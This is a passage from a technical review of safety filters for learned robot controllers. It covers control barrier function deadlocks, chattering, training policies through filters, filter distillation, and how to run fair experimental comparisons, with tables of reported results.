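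A filtered machine can also fail without stopping. Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional example in which the system circles an obstacle forever, whatever the gain. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) show that a CBF filter can keep h positive while other state variables grow without limit (*When are safety filters safe?*). For example, a filter that only keeps a cart on its track might brake so hard that the pole balanced on the cart falls over.

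### Attempts to remove the deadlocks

*No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (Xue and Figueroa, 2026) adds another constraint to the CBF-QP, which requires a robot near an obstacle to move along the edge at or above a set speed. The filter chooses the direction by simulating paths around the obstacle and comparing how close they stay to the goal. At (−1, 0) in the disc example, this constraint would rule out a velocity of zero and send the robot up or down.

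The filter was tested in a simulated hospital and a simulated crowd with three nominal controllers: one that heads straight for the goal, a predictive planner that penalises collisions, and MPPI. An earlier filter that also makes robots circulate around obstacles is included for comparison. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, followed by the percentage without a collision.

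| Setting | Nominal controller | No filter | Standard CBF-QP | Circulation filter | Modified CBF-QP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Straight to the goal | not reported | 75 / 75 | 90 / 85 | 100 / 100 |
| | Predictive planner | 5 / 100 | 15 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 100 / 100 |
| | MPPI | 5 / 90 | 20 / 100 | 55 / 55 | 100 / 100 |
| Crowd | Straight to the goal | not reported | 40 / 100 | 40 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
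| | Predictive planner | 20 / 100 | 20 / 100 | 90 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| | MPPI | 30 / 100 | 50 / 100 | 20 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Robots with the standard filter often failed to reach the goal, but for the two planners the filter was probably not the main cause. Without a filter, the planners reached the goal in only 5% to 30% of runs, and adding the standard filter never lowered that share. The modified filter did so well largely because it steered robots around obstacles that the planners couldn't get past, which is part of the nominal controller's job.

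A test on a real wheeled robot gives clearer evidence of deadlock, because its nominal controller simply headed for the goal. In one task a person kept blocking the robot's path, and in the other it had to leave a C-shaped enclosure. The robot never reached the goal in either task with two versions of the standard filter, but it succeeded in all but one run with the modified filter. Each combination of task and filter was run only five times. Without a filter, this controller would probably have driven into the obstacles, so the standard filter prevented collisions but left the robot deadlocked.

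Another remedy is to tune the controller and the filter together. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the nominal controller's gains, the weights that the filter gives to changes in different directions, and the CBF gain α. The method simulates filtered runs from 512 random starts, then changes the settings to keep the robot closer to the goal during each run and at its end. It allows only settings that would let the nominal controller reach the goal on an empty floor.

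Chen and colleagues tested this tuning on three two-dimensional problems, again with a robot that controls its velocity directly. Inside a disc-shaped safe region, tuning removed both stopping points, one of them stable. Around a single round obstacle, it left only one unstable stopping point, which is the best possible result. In a box with five elliptical obstacles, it removed three stable stopping points and left only unstable ones, and the robot then reached the goal from every sampled start.

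In the disc example, tuning could achieve the same result by lowering the sideways factor from five to below four. However, tuning sacrifices some modularity because it fits the controller to one particular filter and arrangement of obstacles. The experiments also had no velocity limits and used only linear controllers, so they provide little evidence about large neural policies.

### A filter tied to one manoeuvre

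A controller may learn several ways to do a task, but a filter that considers only the top-ranked one can get stuck when that way is blocked. Jun and Joa (2026) tested this in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, using a simulated car park with four spaces and a separate policy trained for each. At every step, the combined controller gives more weight to spaces that are close to the car and in front of it.

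The test compares three predictive filters. The first stays as close as possible to the manoeuvre with the highest weight. The second makes a safe plan for each of the four manoeuvres and carries out the one with the highest reward over the planning horizon. Jun and Joa's own filter makes a single plan x by solving

minimise −log( sum over m of wₘ N(x; μₘ, Cₘ) )
subject to the car's dynamics, its limits and collision avoidance

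Here μₘ is the trajectory that policy m would follow, wₘ is the policy's weight, and N is a bell-shaped distribution around that trajectory with a spread given by Cₘ. A plan scores well if it is close to the trajectory of any policy with a reasonable weight, so the filter can switch to another parking space when it can't reach the preferred one.

Jun and Joa created 50 layouts in which a wall blocked the spaces the car initially favoured, and 50 in which those spaces were open. A run succeeded if the car came within 1.5 metres of any space in 50 seconds without a collision. The table gives the number of successes out of 50.

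| Planning horizon | Layout | Favourite manoeuvre only | Four separate plans | All manoeuvres in one plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Blocked | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| | Open | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 seconds | Blocked | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| | Open | 50 | 17 | 49 |

None of the filtered cars collided, so every failure was a car that did not reach a space in time. With a two-second horizon, the filter tied to one manoeuvre succeeded in 0 of 50 blocked layouts, while the filter that weighed all manoeuvres succeeded in 99 of 100 cases overall. The wall was placed to block the favourite manoeuvre, so the result of 0 does not show how often this failure would happen in an ordinary car park. But with a one-second horizon, the single-manoeuvre filter also failed in every open layout.

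The filter with four separate plans had access to every manoeuvre but still failed in all the blocked layouts. Jun and Joa explain that it compared rewards only over the planning horizon, so it did not account for the longer-term consequences of each manoeuvre. It was also slower, taking 237 to 351 milliseconds per decision with the two-second horizon, compared with about 80 for the single combined plan.

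In open layouts with the two-second horizon, the filter tied to the favourite earned an average total reward of 382, compared with 360 for the combined filter. Considering alternatives helps little when the favourite is available. The unfiltered controller earned 528, but Jun and Joa measured this in a car park without obstacles. Part of the gap therefore comes from driving around obstacles, which would lower any safe controller's reward.

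### A bound on the lost reward

Jun and Joa also derive a limit on how much expected total reward, J, a filter can cost:

J(filtered) ≥ J(nominal) − √2 γε√δ / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest absolute *advantage*, which is the most that one action can raise or lower the nominal policy's expected total reward compared with its usual behaviour. The number δ is an upper limit, over all feasible states, on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the filtered and nominal policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ.

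The bound is very loose when γ is close to 1. Suppose the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01. The total discounted reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, but the bound allows a loss of 1,400, because dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the loss by 10,000.

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) adds up the losses over a run. The other accounts for the changed actions leading to different states, but it is unnecessary because the proof uses the performance difference lemma, a standard result that already evaluates each action in the states the filtered controller visits. Applying the lemma directly gives a maximum loss of √2 ε√δ/(1 − γ), or about 14 in this example. This bound is tighter than the published one whenever γ is above 0.5, but it still assumes that the filter makes its largest change in every state and that every change does as much harm as possible.

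The assumption that δ is finite is a more serious problem. The nominal policy spreads its probability over a continuous range of actions, while the filter in the parking test returns a single action. The divergence between the two is therefore infinite, which makes the bound uninformative. The bound could apply only if the filtered controller kept some randomness in its actions.

### When the controller and filter work against each other

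A controller trained without a filter does not learn from the filter's corrections. Oh and colleagues note that earlier control studies found such a controller may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. These attempts make the machine chatter near the boundary of the safe set.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, trace chattering in predictive filters to the quantity that the filter minimises. A standard filter counts only the correction to the next action, so it may let the machine come very close to the boundary and then correct hard. Their filter counts the corrections over the next M steps:

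minimise the sum of w(j) ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², for j from 0 to M − 1

Here π is the nominal controller, xⱼ and uⱼ are the predicted state and planned action j steps ahead, and w(j) weights each correction. Setting M = 1 gives the standard filter. A larger M makes the filter act earlier but, as with gatekeeper, requires it to simulate the nominal controller.

In one experiment, a small drone's controller tried to fly 1.5 metres to either side of a centre point, although the limit was 0.75 metres. With the standard filter, the drone oscillated by an average of 16.3 centimetres near the limit. With the smoother filter (M = 10), the oscillation fell to 3.6 centimetres. The smoother filter corrected 194 of 497 actions, compared with 76 for the standard filter, but the overall size of the corrections was 31% smaller. A researcher who only counted interventions would therefore conclude that the smoother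 filter interfered more. These figures are averages over five flights per filter.

In a simulation of a cart with a pole, the standard filter chattered, meaning that its commands changed rapidly, even though its model was almost exact. A better model therefore does not necessarily prevent chattering. Chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee, because a model fitted to smooth motion may not accurately predict how a machine responds to such commands.

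Smoothing the transition between the nominal and corrected actions does not always prevent chattering. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that one of its two filters still chattered near the boundary despite a smoothing rule with hand-tuned settings. The other filter, which corrects the reference motion that the controller follows, does not chatter but works on a narrower range of problems.

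### Safe sets that are too small

Designers often shrink a safe set to allow for errors in the model or the network, and this can rule out useful behaviour. Suppose a point-sized robot has to travel from (−3, 0) to (3, 0) between two discs of radius 1 metre, centred at (0, 1.2) and (0, −1.2). The gap is 40 centimetres wide, so the robot can drive straight through, a distance of 6 metres. If the designer adds 20 centimetres to each radius, the gap closes, and the shortest route around a disc is 7.8 metres, which is 30% longer.

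A nominal controller that heads straight for the goal will not take this detour. The filter slows the robot as it enters the narrowing space, and the robot stops where the enlarged discs touch. The extra margin causes a deadlock where the robot could have passed between the original discs.

Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, measured how much a learned safety filter reduced performance on a real robot hand with 16 joints. The hand had to move an object through a long series of target positions without dropping it. The filter added a correction to the hand's commands, and a single weight set how cautious it was. When a motion-capture system tracked the object, the filter cut the number of drops from 16 to 4, but the share of targets reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With about 1,200 targets in each condition, the hand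 missed about 44 more targets and avoided 12 drops. That trade could be worthwhile for a real wineglass but not for a rubber duck, two of the shapes in the test.

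## Does training the controller through the filter remove the loss?

Training through the filter means leaving the filter on while the controller learns. The controller proposes an action, the filter corrects it if necessary, and the reward depends on the corrected action. The controller can then learn which proposals the filter will change and how much those changes reduce later reward. In theory, this removes the whole loss if the filter is perfect and training finds the best possible policy, but real filters are approximate and training often doesn't find that policy.

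### Why the best filtered policy is also the best safe policy

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. When the learner proposes action u in state x, the filter φ turns it into φ(x, u), and the learner receives the reward and next state that φ(x, u) produces. The learning algorithm can treat this *filtered environment* as an ordinary, unconstrained reinforcement learning problem.

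Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, bounded rewards and runs that start in the maximal safe set. It states that the best policy in the filtered environment, when run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

To see why, let S(x) be the set of actions that are certain to keep the system in the maximal safe set. Any policy that sometimes picks an action outside S(x) has some chance of failing, so the policies that never fail are exactly those that always choose from S(x). The best total reward they can earn satisfies

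V(x) = max over u in S(x) of { r(x, u) + γ × expected V(x′) }

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and x′ the next state. In the filtered environment, the best total reward satisfies

V(x) = max over all u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ × expected V(x′) }

A perfect filter replaces every action outside S(x) with one inside it and leaves the others alone. As u runs over all proposals, φ(x, u) therefore runs over exactly the actions in S(x), so the two equations have the same maximum. Because γ is below 1, only one function V satisfies them, and the two best rewards are equal. By the same argument, if a policy comes within ε of the best reward in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe reward.

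If the delivery robot in the previous section trains through the filter, it can learn to propose the right turn around the van, which avoids the detour. The filter lets that turn pass because it is safe.

Oh and colleagues' theorem shows only that an algorithm with a convergence guarantee keeps that guarantee in the filtered environment. It does not guarantee that training will find the best policy. Convergence guarantees cover Q-learning with a table of values, for example, but rarely the neural networks used on robots.

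### What a smaller safe set costs

The proof needs the maximal safe set because φ(x, u) must cover all of S(x). A filter with a smaller safe set covers only part of S(x). Training can find the best policy within the smaller set, but it can't recover the actions that the filter never allows.

For example, the robot in the previous section that got stuck between two enlarged discs could learn to drive around them if it trained through its filter. This would remove the deadlock, but the route would still be 7.8 metres long instead of 6.

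A CBF-QP restricts the controller even when its safe set is maximal. Suppose the cart in the second section starts at rest, 1 metre from the wall, and must get within 10 centimetres of it as soon as possible. With a perfect filter that acts continuously, the cart can accelerate fully for half a metre and then brake fully, completing the trip in 1.55 seconds. With a CBF-QP and a gain of 1, no controller can complete the trip in less than about 2.6 seconds. With a gain of 10, the minimum is 1.56 seconds.

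Zhang and colleagues measured the same effect on a simulated machine much like the cart, which moves between two walls and earns more reward the closer it gets to targets beyond the walls. They used PPO to train controllers through several filters and compared the results with the exact optimum.

| Controller | Total reward | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO trained through an exact CBF filter | −219.40 | 100% |
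| PPO trained through a simplified CBF filter, gain 0.5 | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO trained through a simplified CBF filter, gain 3 | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact filter, training removed nearly all of the loss, as the theorem predicts. The simplified filter does not account for the limit on acceleration. At a gain of 0.5, it kept the machine much slower than necessary, and training could not make up for that. At a gain of 3, it allowed speeds from which the machine could not stop, and PPO learned to use those speeds because they brought the machine closer to the targets. Training through a faulty filter can therefore teach a controller to exploit the fault.

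### Tests with learned filters

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In the Goal task, a simulated car must drive to a fixed point without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it must follow a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. The car's sensors give 72 readings in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for a grid, so the filters used a learned safety value function and fallback policy.

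The experiments tested a value monitor, which checks the learned value, and a rollout monitor, which accepts an action if the fallback policy would then slow the car almost to a stop within 100 steps without a collision. The baselines were soft actor-critic, with each run ending at the first violation, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost.

With the rollout monitor, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task. With the value monitor it had some, but fewer than with either baseline. On Goal, both filtered policies ended with about the same reward as soft actor-critic. CPO got less reward with the same amount of training and caught up only after much longer training. On Circle, the policy trained with the rollout monitor got clearly more reward than all the others.

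The theorem does not predict that last result. A filter cannot raise the best reward a safe policy can earn, so the unfiltered learner must have failed to find a better policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter sped up learning by keeping the car away from the wall, so that more of its experience was useful.

The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. The filter's fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps in simulation, compared with 100,000 for the Goal policy and 150,000 for the Circle policy. The tests show that a good filter need not reduce the final reward. But because they don't include a soft actor-critic policy with a filter added after training, they don't measure how much better it is to train through the filter than to add it later.

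### Adding the filter before or after training

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) made that comparison with a small drone and a predictive filter. It changed ordinary PPO training in three ways. The filter corrected every action, the reward included a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction, and each run started from a state where the filter could find a safe plan.

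In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. The table shows the average reward, out of a possible 250, with the filter on and after it was removed. The last column gives the share of training steps that broke a constraint.

| Training | Reward with filter | Reward without filter | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
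| No filter, penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Through the filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Through the filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

Training through the filter raised the reward by 7% compared with adding the filter to a controller that had learned nothing about the constraints. A simple penalty for violations, at the best weight tried, achieved most of that gain without a filter during training, raising the reward from 200.2 to 210.3. Training through the filter added less than 4 points to that. The standard deviations, which include differences between starting points, were about 14 points or more.

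Flights with a real drone gave similar results. Training through the filter raised the reward by 20% over the controller with no penalty, but by only 1.4% over the controller with a penalty for violations. The filtered controller's commands also changed more abruptly than those of the penalised one.

The filter made a much larger difference during training, when it prevented nearly all violations. The few that remained occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter break a constraint slightly when it could find no other plan. Running the filter made each simulated training step about five times slower. But when they trained with all three changes, the drone reached a reward of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. That reduction matters more when training on real hardware.

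### When many proposals lead to the same action

A filter can also make learning harder. At p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, the cart's CBF-QP with a gain of 1 limits acceleration to at most −0.775 m/s². If the controller proposes −0.5, 0 or +1, the filter applies −0.775 each time, and the reward is the same. If braking at 0.9 m/s² would earn more in the long run, a controller that proposes +1 can't discover this by slightly lowering its proposal, because the filter would still apply −0.775.

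Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. They study how it affects training when the filter is part of the environment, as in the theorem above, and when it is the last layer of the policy, so that the training algorithm differentiates through it. They prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both cases, but the learning process can differ.

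When the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm needs the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposed one. For a single active constraint c·u + b ≥ 0, the correction formula in the second section gives

dφ/du = I − ccᵀ/‖c‖²

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by this matrix deletes the part of the gradient that points along c, which is the direction towards or away from the constraint's boundary. The cart has only one action variable, so nothing is left. With two action variables, the policy can still learn to move along the boundary, but if the correction lands on a corner where two constraints meet, the gradient vanishes completely.

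When the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm relies on a critic that estimates the reward of each proposal, instead of differentiating through the filter. A perfect critic would be flat in the same direction, because proposals that the filter maps to the same action earn the same reward. In practice, the critic has errors, which may leave enough slope for the policy to keep moving.

For some algorithms the choice makes no difference. Markgraf and colleagues prove that A2C, which samples its actions at random and learns the value of states only, makes identical updates in both cases. They therefore looked for differences with TD3, whose policy gives one fixed action per state. They also tested ways to restore the missing gradient by penalising the distance between the proposed and corrected actions. The table gives average rewards (closer to zero is better), using the best of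 four penalty weights for each remedy.

| Task | In environment | In environment, reward penalty | In policy | In policy, extra loss | In policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

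Without a remedy, placing the filter in the policy was clearly worse than placing it in the environment on three of the four tasks, and some training runs never converged. One remedy is an extra loss that penalises only the current correction, and another is a *penalty critic*, a second network that estimates the total of all future corrections. With one of these remedies, the filter in the policy did as well as or better than the filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

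In principle, a penalty on corrections leaves the best policy unchanged, because the best safe policy can propose actions that the filter never corrects and so incurs no penalty. But on the pendulum task, with the filter in the environment, raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 2 lowered the average reward from −13.2 to −45.5. A likely reason is that exploration near the boundary triggers corrections, so a heavy penalty drives the policy away from useful actions.

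On the pendulum task, training with A2C fell far short of the theorem. Without a penalty, its average reward was −177, and the filter corrected it about 170 times per episode. Adding a loss on its average action raised the reward to about −7. The filter was the same in both cases, so it allowed far better behaviour than A2C learned without the extra loss.

### FAITH: a filter and a policy that learn together

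FAITH, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, trains the task policy through a filter that is still learning. It uses four networks and needs no equations of motion.

The first is a safety critic, Q(x, u), with the discounted training target from the fourth section:

(1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), Q(x′, μ(x′)) }

An exact target would use the safest action in the next state x′. A robot with many joints has too many possible actions to search, so a second network, the *backup actor* μ, learns to output the action with the highest Q.

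The third network is the filter. It takes the state and the proposed action and adds a correction to the action in a single pass, without solving an optimisation problem. Its training loss is

‖u − u_nom‖² + λ [δ − Q(x, u)]₊

where u is the corrected action, δ is a small safety margin, and [z]₊ is the positive part of z, as before. The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises actions that the critic rates below the margin. The weight λ grows during training, so the filter begins by changing almost nothing and gradually puts safety first.

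This loss also defines what the filter should do when no action is safe enough. The second term is then positive for every action, so a large λ pushes the filter towards the action with the highest Q. If the filter minimises the loss exactly, the Q of its action is within D²/λ of the highest available Q, where D is the greatest distance between two allowed actions. For a cart with accelerations from −1 to 1, D is 2, so setting λ to 400 keeps the difference to at most 0.01.

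PPO trains the fourth network, the task policy, on the ordinary task reward, with no penalty for corrections. The filter stays fixed during each policy update. The critic, backup actor and filter learn from a large store of past experience. In some runs, which PPO does not use, the backup actor takes over part of the time so that the critic also trains on what happens after safe actions.

Zhang and colleagues removed one part at a time on a version of the Circle task. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

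| Version | Total reward | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 19.20 | 100% |
| Task policy not trained through the filter | 8.96 | 98.44% |
| New task policy trained through the finished filter | 18.46 | 100% |
| No runs by the backup actor | 18.17 | 97.66% |
| Search over sampled actions instead of the filter network | 18.84 | 96.88% |
| A quarter of the maximum λ | 18.98 | 95.31% |

Without training through the filter, the reward fell by more than half. This is the largest benefit of training through a filter in any of these studies, but its exact size is uncertain because the lower figure had a standard deviation of 5.21 and the change affected the filter as well as the policy. According to Zhang and colleagues, a policy that doesn't adapt proposes more unsafe actions, which fill the stored experience and may make a good filter harder to learn. On the machine between two walls,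 the reward fell by only 4% without training through the filter.

The new policy trained through the finished filter did almost as well as the full method, so the two networks don't have to learn together. Engineers could reuse a filter with a different controller, as long as they train that controller through it.

The search over sampled actions used the same critic and task policy as the full method. For each rejected proposal, it tried 1,025 actions and picked the closest one the critic accepted. It was 18 times slower than the full method and also less safe, possibly because the policy had learned to work with the filter network's corrections and the search produced different ones.

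In the humanoid walking test described earlier, FAITH was as safe as the most cautious hand-designed CBF filters and earned more reward. The CBF filters corrected a walking policy that had never trained with them, but the designs also differed in other ways, so the test is only weak evidence about the effect of training through a filter. The CBF filters treated the robot as a disc with a 40-centimetre radius that could change its velocity instantly, and they could adjust only the walking speed and direction. FAITH could move every joint, for example to pull an arm out of the protected area.

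In the harder task, where each run started with a push, Zhang and colleagues looked separately at the runs in which every controller entered the protected area. FAITH's deepest intrusion was on average 40% smaller than with no filter and 7% smaller than with the best CBF gain. The 7% difference is small compared with the variation between runs. They also ran FAITH on a real humanoid but report no failure rates for the robot.

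FAITH has no formal guarantee. The theorem of Oh and colleagues would apply if FAITH's filter were perfect, but Zhang and colleagues state that discounting, a finite λ and learning errors all prevent the filter from being perfect.

### Policies that absorb the filter

If a policy has learned never to propose an unsafe action, it might no longer need the filter. This would be useful for teams of robots, because a joint filter must know every robot's position and proposed action. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) measured 16.9 milliseconds per decision for a joint CBF-QP filter with 20 robots, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for a policy running on each robot.

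Training through the filter does not by itself produce such a policy. In the drone test of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, removing the filter cut the reward from 214.1 to 31.2, because the policy had come to rely on the corrections. Making the correction penalty ten times larger prevented the drop in reward, but some violations remained.

CBF-RL (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem through the reward. It trains a single machine's policy through a CBF filter, penalises the filter's corrections, and adds a reward term based on the CBF condition. After training, the policy runs without the filter.

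Gadipudi and colleagues argue that training a policy through the filter causes two problems. The training data doesn't show the consequences of unsafe proposals, so a critic may rate those proposals highly. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the policy never learns what to do in one. Their method, published in November 2026, has a separate remedy for each problem.

To avoid overrating unsafe proposals, the policy learns only from the corrected actions that the robots carried out, and it copies the more successful ones more closely. To cover near-collisions, a program generates states in which robots are about to hit each other or an obstacle. The training filter computes a safe action for each state, and the policy learns to imitate it. Gadipudi and colleagues call this second part *distillation*. It requires no actual near-collisions, because the filter can compute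 a safe action without moving a robot.

They tested each part on simulated robots that control their acceleration and sense only what is nearby. They trained every policy with three robots and four obstacles, and tested it without a filter. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, followed by the percentage of robots that reached their goals.

| Training | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
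|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.0 / 93.4 | 7.0 / 99.6 |
| Distillation only | 0.0 / 93.2 | 2.0 / 92.6 |
| Corrected actions only | 8.0 / 99.9 | 100 / 99.9 |
| Soft actor-critic with distillation | 0.0 / 95.4 | 13.0 / 99.6 |
| Soft actor-critic through the filter | 98.3 / 100 | 100 / 99.7 |

Distillation accounts for most of the safety. A policy trained only to imitate the filter was as safe as the full method with three robots. With 16 robots it was safer, but fewer of them reached their goals. A soft actor-critic policy trained through the filter without distillation led to collisions in almost every episode.

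The full method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six settings with one or three robots and local sensing. CBF-RL collided in at most 2.7% of episodes with one robot, but in up to 44% with three. CBF-RL was designed for single robots, and Gadipudi and colleagues had to adapt it to teams themselves, so the 44% figure is weak evidence of how well it works with one robot. In 17 of 18 flights with three or five real drones, every drone using the distilled policies reached its goal without touching anything.

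### What is lost when the filter goes

A filter checks the action in the state the machine is actually in. Once the filter is gone, safety depends on how closely the policy imitates it in states that training may not have covered. Gadipudi and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting danger for robots that control their velocity directly. Let ν be the amount by which the policy's action violates the CBF condition, or zero if it satisfies it. Over a time step Δt, the barrier value then changes according to

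h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h(now) − Δt ν

Each step can add a new error of at most Δt ν, but it also multiplies the old error by 1 − αΔt, so errors don't keep accumulating. If ν never exceeds some value ν_max, and h starts at zero or more, h never falls below −ν_max/α. In the tests, the gain α was 3 and the filter kept robots 7.5 centimetres further from obstacles than necessary, so no robot can hit an obstacle as long as ν stays below 0.225 m/s.

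Training cannot ensure that ν stays below this limit everywhere, because it measures ν only in sampled states. The paper therefore also gives a bound on the probability of hitting a particular obstacle at a given step:

probability ≤ C × average of ν² / (αρ)²

where ρ is the extra distance, the average is over the distillation states, and C allows for the difference between those states and the ones the robots actually visit. For a policy with five robots, the reported values (a typical ν of 0.05 m/s and a C of at most 0.83) give a bound of about 4% per step. Episodes can last 1,000 steps, and adding up the bound over the steps passes 100% after about 25 of them. In tests, this policy collided in only 0.7% of episodes. The bound is correct but far too loose to certify a whole episode, so the evidence for safety comes from the tests.

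For robots that control their acceleration, such as those in the table above, the corresponding bound has an extra term that can use up most of the margin. For these robots, Gadipudi and colleagues rely on measured collision rates, which in random layouts stayed below 1% for teams of up to 16 robots and reached 3.3% for teams of 20.

### Building the filter into the network

A safe-by-design network avoids this loss by keeping the constraint inside the policy. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee et al., 2026) starts with a valid control barrier function (CBF) and a network that proposes an action. If the action satisfies the CBF condition and the machine's limits, the network outputs it unchanged. Otherwise, the last layer calculates candidate actions on the constraint boundaries, discards those that break any other constraint, and outputs the remaining candidate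 closest to the proposal. A learned term adjusts where on a boundary a candidate lies.

This layer does the same job as a filter, but it uses explicit formulas instead of a quadratic program, and the network trains with it in place from the start. A second network learns a gain that can vary by state, so the controller can be cautious in some states and permissive in others.

They tested the design in simulation on a point robot that had to reach a goal among three obstacles. The cost measured how far the robot's actions departed from those of an unsafe nominal controller.

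| Controller | Cost | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|
| CBF-QP, gain 0.1 | 1,095 | 0% |
| CBF-QP, gain 10 | 379 | 0% |
| Ordinary network with a penalty for violations | 19 million | 2.67% |
| Safe-by-design network with a learned gain | 226 | 0% |

The cost was 40% lower than with the better of the two fixed gains, but Zhao and colleagues tried no gains between 0.1 and 10 or above 10. The standard deviation of the lower cost was large, at 95. The network saved a modest amount of computing time, taking 11.3 seconds to run the test compared with 13.6 for the CBF-QP. The number of candidates also grows quickly with the number of constraints when the machine has several action variables.

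The safety proof covers every state in the safe set, but it assumes that the barrier function is valid and that an allowed action exists in every state for whatever gain the second network has learned. Replacing the given barrier with a learned one would bring back the problem of verifying that the barrier is valid.

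## What does a fair comparison with a safety filter require?

When a learned safe controller beats a task policy with a safety filter, the gap may come from the task policy, the filter, how researchers combined them, or the choice of test runs. Additional control experiments can separate these causes.

### Four control runs

Suppose the baseline is a nominal controller with a learned filter. Researchers can test four versions of it from the same starting states:

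- the nominal controller alone
- the nominal controller with an exact filter, whose safety value function comes from a formula or a fine grid
- the nominal controller with the learned filter
- a new policy that trained through the learned filter and still runs with it

Adding the exact filter shows how much performance this particular controller loses when it is made safe. Replacing the exact filter with the learned one shows how learning errors change that performance. Retraining the controller with the filter in place shows how much of the loss came from a mismatch between the two. If a learned safe controller also beats the retrained controller, its advantage is more likely to come from learning the task and safety together.

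*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation* (2024) compares its own controller, which optimises safety and performance together, with unfiltered MPPI and MPPI with a grid-based filter on a problem with two state variables. Unfiltered MPPI broke the safety constraint when it planned 20 steps ahead, but stayed safe with 100 steps, at a cost of 4.55. Filtered MPPI had a cost of 4.95, and the paper's controller had a cost of 3.51. If the filtered version also planned 100 steps ahead, about 72% of its extra cost relative to the paper's controller was present without the filter.

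For machines with too many state variables for a grid, researchers can run this test on a smaller version of the task.

### Choices that can decide the result

| Choice | Sign of a wrong choice | Control run that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal controller | It does badly even where there is nothing to avoid | No filter |
| Training through the filter | The controller keeps proposing actions that the filter rejects | Retrained policy |
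| Gain or safety margin | A small change in the setting greatly changes safety or reward | Learned filter at several settings |
| Model and input limits | The filter commands actions that the machine cannot perform | Exact filter with the true limits |
| Starting states | Even the best possible control fails from some starts | Exact filter |
| Validation of the filter | The system fails from states that the filter calls safe, or the filter blocks harmless actions | Learned filter next to the exact filter |

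The nominal controller should perform well on the task. Otherwise the comparison mostly measures that controller's weaknesses, which explain much of the cost gap that Tayal and colleagues reported for filtered MPPI.

A retrained policy can also do badly for reasons unrelated to the filter's quality. Markgraf and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor policy affected by action aliasing. After 50 updates, the policy still proposed an unsafe action, which the filter replaced with a safe action that was not the best one available. Researchers should therefore try at least one penalty on corrections before concluding that retraining does not help. They should exclude that penalty from the reward they report, because it is a training aid and not part of the task.

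A fair comparison requires similar tuning effort for the safety filter and the learned controller. FAITH's lead over a hand-designed filter, for example, depended heavily on the filter's gain. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) shows how much tuning can matter. It compares three reward designs for connected vehicles at an intersection, which respectively penalise actions that violate a CBF condition, short distances, and short times to collision. Averaged over all the settings tried, the total reward was 7.2 for the CBF design, −2.8 for distance and −2.3 for time to collision. At each design's best setting, the rewards were 8.5, 4.5 and 7.7.

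The CBF design's lead over the time-to-collision design therefore shrinks from 9.5 points to 0.8. The average shows how easy a method is to tune, but it also depends on which settings the researchers include. The best settings for both designs were at the edge of the tested range, so a wider search might have improved either one.

A filter that ignores input limits can appear to perform better than any real filter could. Suppose the cart from the second section is half a metre from the wall and can brake at 1 m/s², but its filter assumes 2 m/s². The filter will allow speeds up to 1.41 m/s, although the highest safe speed is 1 m/s. A simulator that carries out the impossible braking command will show a fast, safe trip. If the simulator enforces the real braking limit, a cart that starts braking at 1.41 m/s hits the wall at 1 m/s.

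The safety filter and the learned controller should also have the same knowledge of the dynamics. If only one has the equations of motion, researchers should say so, and they should count all the data each used, including any used to train the filter.

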